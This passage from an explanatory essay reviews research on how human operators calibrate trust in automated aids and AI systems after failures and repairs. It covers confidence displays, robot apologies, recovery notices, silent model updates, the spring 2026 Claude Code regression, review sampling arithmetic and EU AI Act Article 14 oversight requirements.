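The researchers counted a hit when someone accepted a correct recommendation and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate. People using the 65% aid scored fewer hits than people using the 90% aid with the basic display, but there was no clear difference with the fuller display. Across both aids, the fuller display raised the hit rate from 88% to 94% and cut the average time for a correct decision from 18 to 13.5 seconds.

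The fuller display had no detectable effect on trust, which averaged 2.3 out of 5 for the 65% aid and 3.1 for the 90% aid. People therefore made better use of a mediocre aid without trusting it more. A fuller display might also help an operator who still underestimates a recovered aid, because good reasons for a recommendation can justify accepting it even when the aid has a poor reputation.

The fuller display did not help people reject wrong advice. People who had it rejected 65% of the wrong recommendations from the aid that was right 90% of the time, and 76% of those from the aid that was right 65% of the time. The researchers suggest that people examined the reasons less closely when the aid was usually right. The evidence for this is modest, partly because the more accurate aid gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations.

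Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found a similar pattern with 131 students and an aid that was 75% reliable. Each student completed 100 missions with a sparse display and 100 with a fuller one. The fuller display helped them accept correct advice and made them more inclined to agree with the aid in general, but it did not lead them to reject wrong advice more often.

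Neither study measured recovery after a failure. The aid's reliability stayed the same throughout each session, and the researchers asked people about their trust in the aid, not for an estimate of how often it was right.

In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020), participants watched a simulated squad of soldiers with a small robot that sometimes interpreted a situation incorrectly. In some runs, the robot's display also showed the reasoning behind its decisions. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), people who saw an error kept rating the robot's reliability lower even when no more errors followed. Their ratings improved slowly, whether or not they could see the robot's reasoning. They also remained less confident in their own assessments.

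Some of that lower rating was probably justified. For someone who initially considers every success rate equally likely, the best estimate is 95% after 20 successes in 20 events and 91% after 19 in 20. An old mistake should still count in the estimate after people see the robot's reasoning behind it, unless that reasoning also shows that the mistake can't happen again.

### Showing the aid's confidence

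Tatasciore and colleagues also tested confidence labels. About half of their students saw each of the aid's recommendations labeled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60% reliability. The two labels were equally common, so the aid was 75% reliable overall.

The students who saw such labels did no better overall than those who didn't. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The labels could have helped, because someone who is right 80% of the time alone would be right 85% of the time by following the highly confident advice and ignoring the rest.

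Labels may work better when they separate good advice from bad more sharply. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow its wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% when it was low. Rejecting all low-confidence advice was a good rule in the experiment, and some pilots reported using it.

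A confidence label can correct an operator's expectations during a failure only if the label changes when the aid's accuracy does. Suppose a dirty lens cuts the accuracy of "highly confident" advice from 90% to 50%, but the aid applies the label as often as before. An operator who believes the label will then overestimate the accuracy of that advice by 40 percentage points.

### Apologies

Researchers studying trust after failures often test apologies. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 students work with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks in one task and counted them in another. In each task, the robot first succeeded and displayed a happy face. It then failed, as planned, before displaying a sad face, apologising and asking for a second chance.

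| Average trust (0–100) | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

Trust regained 44% of its loss in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in how friendly and communicative the robot seemed. In the delivery task, ratings of its competence and consistency fell from the 70s to the low 50s after the failure and returned only to the low 60s. These ratings are fairly close to perceived reliability, because the questionnaire defined each answer as a percentage of the time. For example, agreeing that the robot "is reliable" meant that it was reliable 61% to 80% of the time.

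Every participant received the apology, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without one. It is also unclear whether the competence ratings should have recovered at all, because the robot had done nothing new between the failure and the apology. After one success and one failure in the first task, someone with no earlier opinion of the robot would estimate its success rate at 50%. Fully restoring the competence ratings without any new success would probably have made people overconfident.

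Participants' willingness to continue also depended on the robot's record. After one failure, 90% would have given it another chance, but only 63% would after two. Several of the participants most sceptical of robots said that on a construction site, immediate action mattered more than an apology.

Studies with a comparison group suggest that attempts to repair trust in a robot have little effect. Esterwood and Robert combined 22 such studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared a repair attempt with none. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but that the overall effect was so small that Esterwood called it "not practically meaningful". The World Economic Forum (2023) describes a study by the same two researchers in which none of the strategies tested (apologies, denials, explanations and promises)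 fully restored trust after three failures.

### What a recovery notice should contain

A recovery notice is a message that operators receive after a system is repaired. In the ship case it might read: "A faulty sensor caused errors in cases 41 to 80. A technician has replaced it. Since then, the aid has classified 72 of 80 ships correctly." The notice covers what failed, what changed, and the results since the repair, including the number of cases.

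*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) tested explanations of a failure after people encountered a hazard with a human or robot partner. When the partner explained that it had failed to detect the threat, ratings of its trustworthiness, including its ability, recovered. When it explained that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk, only the ability ratings recovered.

Explaining what changed may also help repair trust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compared a short explanation, a long one, a denial, and an apology that included a promise. The long explanation repaired trust best. In one version, the robot said that a smudge on its cameras had caused the mistake and that a staff member had cleaned the lens. Since the message gave both the cause and the repair, the result doesn't show which mattered more. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) cites evidence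 that people consider a robot more capable if its apology includes a plan for fixing the error.

Promising to do better is risky because the system may fail again. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites a study in which a robot made such a promise after a failure and then failed again. Trust fell further than when the robot had offered no response to its first failure. Showing that the system has improved seems safer. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports that this has raised trust above its original level.

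| Part of the notice | Tested after a failure? |
|---|---|
| What failed | Yes, with ratings of trustworthiness |
| What changed | Yes, in one message with the cause, using trust as the outcome |
| Results since the repair | Partly: demonstrated improvement raised trust, but Barg-Walkow and Rogers tested stated percentages only as introductions |
| Number of cases | Apparently not |

No experiment seems to have tested all four parts together or measured whether they make percentage estimates more accurate. The case for combining them is based mainly on what a careful operator could infer from each part.

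Knowing what changed helps an operator decide which past outcomes still matter. In the ship example, an operator who reads the notice can leave out the 40 bad cases. The aid was right in 108 of the other 120, or 90%.

A repair notice also reduces the number of new outcomes an operator needs to correct the estimate. Suppose an ideal observer knows that the aid is right either 90% or 50% of the time. Without a notice, the observer might start at odds of 50 to 1 against recovery to the 90% level. After nine successes and one mistake, the odds are still slightly against recovery, and the observer estimates the aid's reliability at 68%. If a technician reports a repair, and such repairs work four times out of five, the observer starts at 4 to 1 in favour. The same ten outcomes then give an estimate just below 90%.

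If the repair has not worked and the aid is right in only five of the first ten cases, the observer's estimate falls to 51%, despite the technician's report. Someone who receives the notice but sees no later results would keep an estimate of 82%, even though the aid is still right only half the time.

The number of cases matters because the same percentage can be strong or weak evidence.

| Result since the repair | Plausible range for actual reliability (95% confidence) |
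|---|---|
| 9 of 10 right | 60–98% |
| 72 of 80 right | 82–95% |
| 360 of 400 right | 87–93% |

An aid that has recovered only to 80% still has about a 38% chance of getting at least nine of ten cases right, but only about a 1.3% chance of getting at least 72 of 80 right. The notice should also count every case since the repair, because if its writer can choose the best ten-case stretch, even a poor aid will eventually produce one that looks good.

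### Keeping a running record

A recovery notice covers one past failure that someone has already noticed, so it can't help with an unannounced drop in reliability. A running record, such as a display of how many of the last 50 recommendations were right, can show both drops and recoveries if someone finds out the correct answers.

The reliability a record shows depends on the period it covers. These are the figures that different records would show at the end of the ship case, when the aid's actual reliability is 90%.

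| Cases in the record | Correct | Displayed reliability |
|---|---|---|
| All 160 | 128 | 80% |
| Last 100 | 82 | 82% |
| Last 40 | 36 | 90% |

A lifetime total would reproduce the operator's underestimate almost exactly. Even after another 500 cases at 90%, it would be only about 88%. A short record reflects a change sooner, but chance makes a 40-case record vary more than twice as much as a 200-case one. Showing a recent record beside a longer one would let operators see both a possible change and how much evidence supports it. After a documented repair, the record should also include a separate count starting from that date.

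It is uncertain how much operators would revise their estimates if they were shown a count of the system's successes. In Holland and Neyedli's 2025 study, trust stayed flat even though people saw the correct answer after every image, but they had to keep any tally themselves. A displayed count might help people who leave their estimate unchanged after each unsurprising success, because they could see that the system had succeeded in 72 of 80 cases.

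A record that includes only the advice operators accepted stops changing once they stop using the aid. Checking a random tenth of all recommendations, whether or not operators follow them, would avoid this. But the record would update slowly, since replacing all the old outcomes in a 40-case record would take about 400 recommendations.

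## What this means for people overseeing AI systems

Someone who supervises a chatbot, a coding assistant or a medical AI model has much the same problem as the ship operator. They have to judge whether a run of bad answers comes from an unreliable system or from bad luck. If the system changes, their estimate of its reliability will lag behind because it is based on old outcomes.

Judging an AI model's reliability is in some ways harder than judging the vessel aid's. Developers replace and update AI models, sometimes without announcing it, so the system that works well after a failure may not be the one that worked well before. The same model may also be excellent at one task and poor at another. And people often consult AI because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice when it is wrong.

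### An adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) tested how people respond to an AI adviser when nobody reveals the right answers. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

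| Experiment | Told the right answers? | Adviser always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People who got explicit feedback relied much less on the bad adviser. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time persuaded people about as well as one that had been right every time. The 10-point gap in the last row could be due to chance, but groups of about 50 people are too small to rule out a modest advantage for the good adviser.

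Experiment 3 is the better test because the researchers randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. It also used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Experiments 1 and 2 used one of the questions students were least sure about, and Jones and colleagues calculated that about 40% would have switched by chance on those questions. The 61% in the first row is therefore less alarming than it looks, though still clearly above 40%.

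In Experiment 2, students without feedback judged that the always-right adviser was wrong slightly less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both advisers equally.

The design made learning without feedback unusually hard. Each student had been wrong about two of the first four questions, and the adviser agreed with them on two. Someone who is right half the time will agree with a good or bad adviser half the time, so the students couldn't judge the adviser by counting agreements. A doctor who is right 90% of the time could learn more from disagreements with an AI model. The experiments also involved only five short conversations, and no one earned money for correct answers.

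The fourth experiment, in which everyone got feedback, compared AI advisers with human ones. On the first question where adviser and participant disagreed, 83% of people accepted the AI's answer and 50% accepted the human's. The AI's share rose only slightly after a perfect record, but fell to 55% after a mixed one. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and people lose it only when they see evidence of errors. But in the vessel drop experiment, people underestimated the aid at first. Overestimation is probably the greater danger with a fluent AI system whose answers nobody checks.

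### Errors on easy and difficult tasks

Users can see some AI errors for themselves, such as a diagram with a missing arrow. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a preregistered study from April 2026, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool made one, three or five errors, all on the simplest diagrams for some participants and all on the most complex for others.

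Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. A computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best bid for someone who cares only about average winnings is $0.50 times their estimate of the tool's chance of success. Each bid therefore implies a probability, shown in the third column.

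| Success rate participants had seen | Average bid | Chance of success that would justify the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

Participants used a tool less when it made more errors, as the researchers had predicted. But a 40-point difference in the success rate changed the implied probability by only 12 points, and people who had seen the best tool bid far less than its record justified. Some of that caution may have been unrelated to the tool. Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may have doubted their skill, and many people dislike gambling even at good odds.

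Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Bids averaged $0.23 and $0.25 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true difference could also be as large as three cents, about as much as two extra errors lowered bids, so the result is weak evidence against the earlier target-detection experiments, in which failures on easy trials did lower trust. The researchers suggest that people may tolerate a strange pattern of errors if they can learn it. The pattern in this study was simple, because the diagrams came in order of complexity and every error fell at one end, but errors at work are probably less regular.

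### One estimate for several tasks

People who use one AI model for many tasks need to estimate its reliability separately for each task, but they seem to do this only partly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports the original experiment behind the data on unchanged estimates. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images, and participants did the three tasks in random order.

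Each additional 10 points in a person's final estimate on one task went with a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher on the next. If one person finished the grammar task believing the AI was 40% reliable, and another finished the image task believing 90%, their starting estimates for travel planning would differ by 15 to 20 points, even though they were about to use the same travel planner. Some carry-over is sensible in real life, since a model that is good at one thing is often good at others. It didn't help here because the researchers had fixed the three accuracy levels in advance.

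Ten cases did little to correct a bad start, since people revised their estimates by only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. Biswas and colleagues later reanalyzed the data and found that most of that shortfall came from answers that did not change at all. The answers that did change moved about 95% as much as Bayes' rule required, although selecting only those answers makes people look better at revising than they are.

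### Correcting a system that stays the same

Many overseers mark an AI system's mistakes so that developers can improve it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (July 2026), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan studied whether this work changes how accurate the system seems. In their first experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 images from a system that looked for human faces. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Some heard that the system was learning from their corrections, although its accuracy was 80% in every round.

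Estimates of the system's accuracy fell from the first round to the third, and people who had redrawn boxes were more inclined to think that it had got worse. The paper's abstract states that giving corrections lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but the evidence from this experiment is weak, because the effect on accuracy estimates was borderline (*p* = 0.050) and trust did not differ significantly. The evidence is stronger in an earlier study by the same researchers, *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), in which corrections lowered both measures "regardless of whether the system accuracy improved".

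Two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 computing students, used a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It too was 80% accurate throughout, but people thought it was improving. Even those who gave no feedback thought so, and the effect persisted when the order of the passages varied. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest the results differed because a misplaced box is plainly wrong, whereas people can come to agree with a system's choice of important words. But the text system also displayed the words behind each decision, and its rounds were half as long, so the subjectivity of the task may not be the reason.

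The researchers excluded anyone who often couldn't tell right results from wrong ones, but the remaining participants still perceived a decline in one task and an improvement in the other when nothing had changed. A reviewer's impression that a system is getting better or worse is therefore poor evidence on its own, but it is a reason to measure the system's performance.

### New versions under an old name

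*Update Opacity* (2026) describes how a user's mental model can still reflect an earlier version of a system after developers retrain it, change its interface or replace software it depends on. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) reports that updates have substantially reduced the joint performance of people and AI, which recovered as users learned how the new version behaved. Even an update that improves a model overall can reduce joint performance if the new version fails on cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

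*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had reduced its performance. It also cites a finding by Pareek and colleagues that merely telling users about an update can help repair trust after a failure. This is another reason to include results in a recovery notice.

AI systems often change without an announcement. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) compared the answers that xAI's Grok 4 gave on its website and through its programming interface. In October 2025, the website version gave scores from 10 to 92 on the same prompt, which tested whether it would endorse ethnonationalist pseudo-science. Two weeks later, its scores were all between 70 and 75, with no documented version change. The average score through the programming interface was 24.8 both times. These results come from a single prompt, but they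 illustrate that systems with the same model name can behave very differently.

Complaints from users don't reliably show that a system has got worse. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, and used only models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. In 2024, when most people voted, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. People's standards had apparently risen along with the quality of AI in general.

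This would also affect projects like Code Canary, which Benenson (2026) announced in *Introducing*. Code Canary collects developers' ratings of their sessions with AI coding tools, so that a fall in ratings can serve as an early warning. But if developers become pickier, the ratings will fall even if the tool hasn't changed.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

User complaints about an AI system are sometimes right. In March and April 2026, many developers complained that Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in the software around the models.

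| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write very short messages | 16 to 20 April | Worse code, and a 3% drop on one evaluation |

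Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Anthropic had found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. Weeks of testing before the third change had also found no decline. Only a broader set of evaluations revealed the 3% drop.

A single developer could hardly have confirmed a drop of that size by counting. If the success rate fell from 90% to 87%, a perfect counter would need about 1,200 tasks, according to the formula, to reduce the risks of a false report and a missed drop to 5% each. Users may have noticed because the failures were strange as well as more frequent, or because the three changes together did more harm than the one figure suggests.

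Anthropic's account doesn't show whether developers still underrated Claude Code in May. Anthropic measured the effect of one change and received many complaints, but the account includes no user estimates of how often the tool was right, before or after the repairs. To find out whether underestimation lasts, a company would have to run the same test tasks throughout and ask the same users what percentage of the time the tool was right before, during and after the failure.

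### How much to check

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 replies to customers, and 40 of them (4%) are wrong. A reviewer takes two minutes to check a reply and catches 80% of the wrong ones. Each wrong reply that gets through later costs 100 minutes of someone's time. (The reviewer never rejects a correct reply, to keep the sums simple.)

If a share *e* of the replies is wrong, checking one saves an average of 0.8 × 100 × *e* = 80*e* minutes, which is more than the two minutes the check takes when *e* is above 2.5%. A second, independent reviewer would catch 80% of the fifth of errors that the first one missed, saving another 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 × *e* = 16*e* minutes per reply. A second check is therefore worthwhile only when *e* is above 12.5%.

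| Believed error rate | Checks per reply | Review time | Wrong replies sent | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 0 minutes | 40 | 4,000 minutes |
| 4% (correct) | One | 2,000 minutes | 8 | 2,800 minutes |
| 15% | Two | 4,000 minutes | 1.6 | 4,160 minutes |

Believing the error rate is 1% wastes 1,200 minutes and believing it is 15% wastes 1,360, but the second mistake is much easier to discover. A reviewer who expects 150 wrong replies and checks them all will find about 32 in the first round instead of the expected 120. A reviewer who expects 10 checks nothing, so only a complaint can reveal the other 30. In disuse, operators who stop using an aid keep too low an estimate of its reliability, whereas people who go on using a system but stop checking it can keep an estimate that is too high.

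Checking a random sample of 200 replies can correct either belief. The sample would contain about eight wrong replies, which gives a 95% range of 2.0% to 7.7% for the true error rate and rules out both 1% and 15%. The sample doesn't have to be very precise, because any estimate between 2.5% and 12.5% leads to the right decision here. But 50 replies would be too few, because there is a 13% chance that none of them would be wrong. At two minutes each, the 200 checks take 400 minutes. If they show that every reply needs a check, none of that time is wasted, because these 200 would have been checked anyway.

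The sample needs a more careful check than the routine one, since a reviewer who misses a fifth of the errors would report an error rate of 3.2% instead of 4%. The sample also needs known answers. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that an AI model's accuracy fell within the first 20 turns of a conversation, while its replies remained coherent and for a time became more consistent with each other. A monitor that checked only for incoherent replies would have missed the failure.

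When replies aren't simply right or wrong, a reviewer's standards may drift. One way to detect this is to mix in unlabelled replies saved from an older version. If the reviewer rates those lower than before, the standard has changed. Chen and colleagues did something similar with the Arena votes. When they used votes on other unchanged models to estimate the drift, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

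### Separate samples for each task and version

Now suppose that half of the 1,000 replies are about opening hours and 1% of them are wrong, while the other half are about refunds and 7% are wrong. The overall error rate is still 4%, which would justify checking everything, for a total of 2,800 minutes. An operator who sampled the two topics separately would find that only the refund replies need a check. Checking only those would take 2,200 minutes, including the time lost to the five wrong replies about opening hours that nobody catches.

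Combining error records from different versions of a system can hide a failure. Suppose 4% of 1,000 sampled replies from an old version were wrong, and 12 of the first 100 from the new version are wrong. The combined error rate is 4.7%, but the new version's observed rate is 12%, with a 95% range of 7% to 20%. An overseer should therefore start a new count whenever the model, its instructions or the software around it changes. Because some changes come without notice, the overseer also has to keep checking a small random sample of replies even when nothing seems to have changed.

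Suppose the overseer checks 50 random replies a week and investigates if five or more are wrong. With a true error rate of 4%, the overseer would get a false alarm in about one week in 20. If the rate rose to 12%, the overseer would detect the change in the first week 73% of the time and within two weeks 93% of the time.

Sampling should also continue after a repair, because the repair may not have worked and the system may fail again for another reason. Anthropic fixed the second Claude Code problem on 10 April and introduced the third six days later. Operators can check less as good results accumulate on the repaired version. In the example, 119 sampled replies without an error would rule out an error rate of 2.5% or more with 95% confidence.

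### What Article 14 requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much.

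Under the 2024 text, this would apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Organisations should therefore take their deadlines from the Act as amended.

Article 14 mentions overreliance but not underreliance, so it offers little protection against an overseer who keeps rejecting good output after a failure. It also doesn't require anyone to measure an error rate, let alone separately for each task and version. Article 15 comes closer by requiring providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions, as does Article 72 by requiring them to collect data on its performance throughout its life. But the provider's figure may not hold for the tasks an organisation uses the system for,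 and the organisation may have no sample of its own to check it against.

Being aware of automation bias also doesn't replace feedback on whether the system was right. Participants in the phone-screen experiment were watching for a decline and still needed dozens of cases to notice a 10-point drop. Jones and colleagues told students that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically about its information, but students who never learned the right answers followed the worst adviser as readily as the best.
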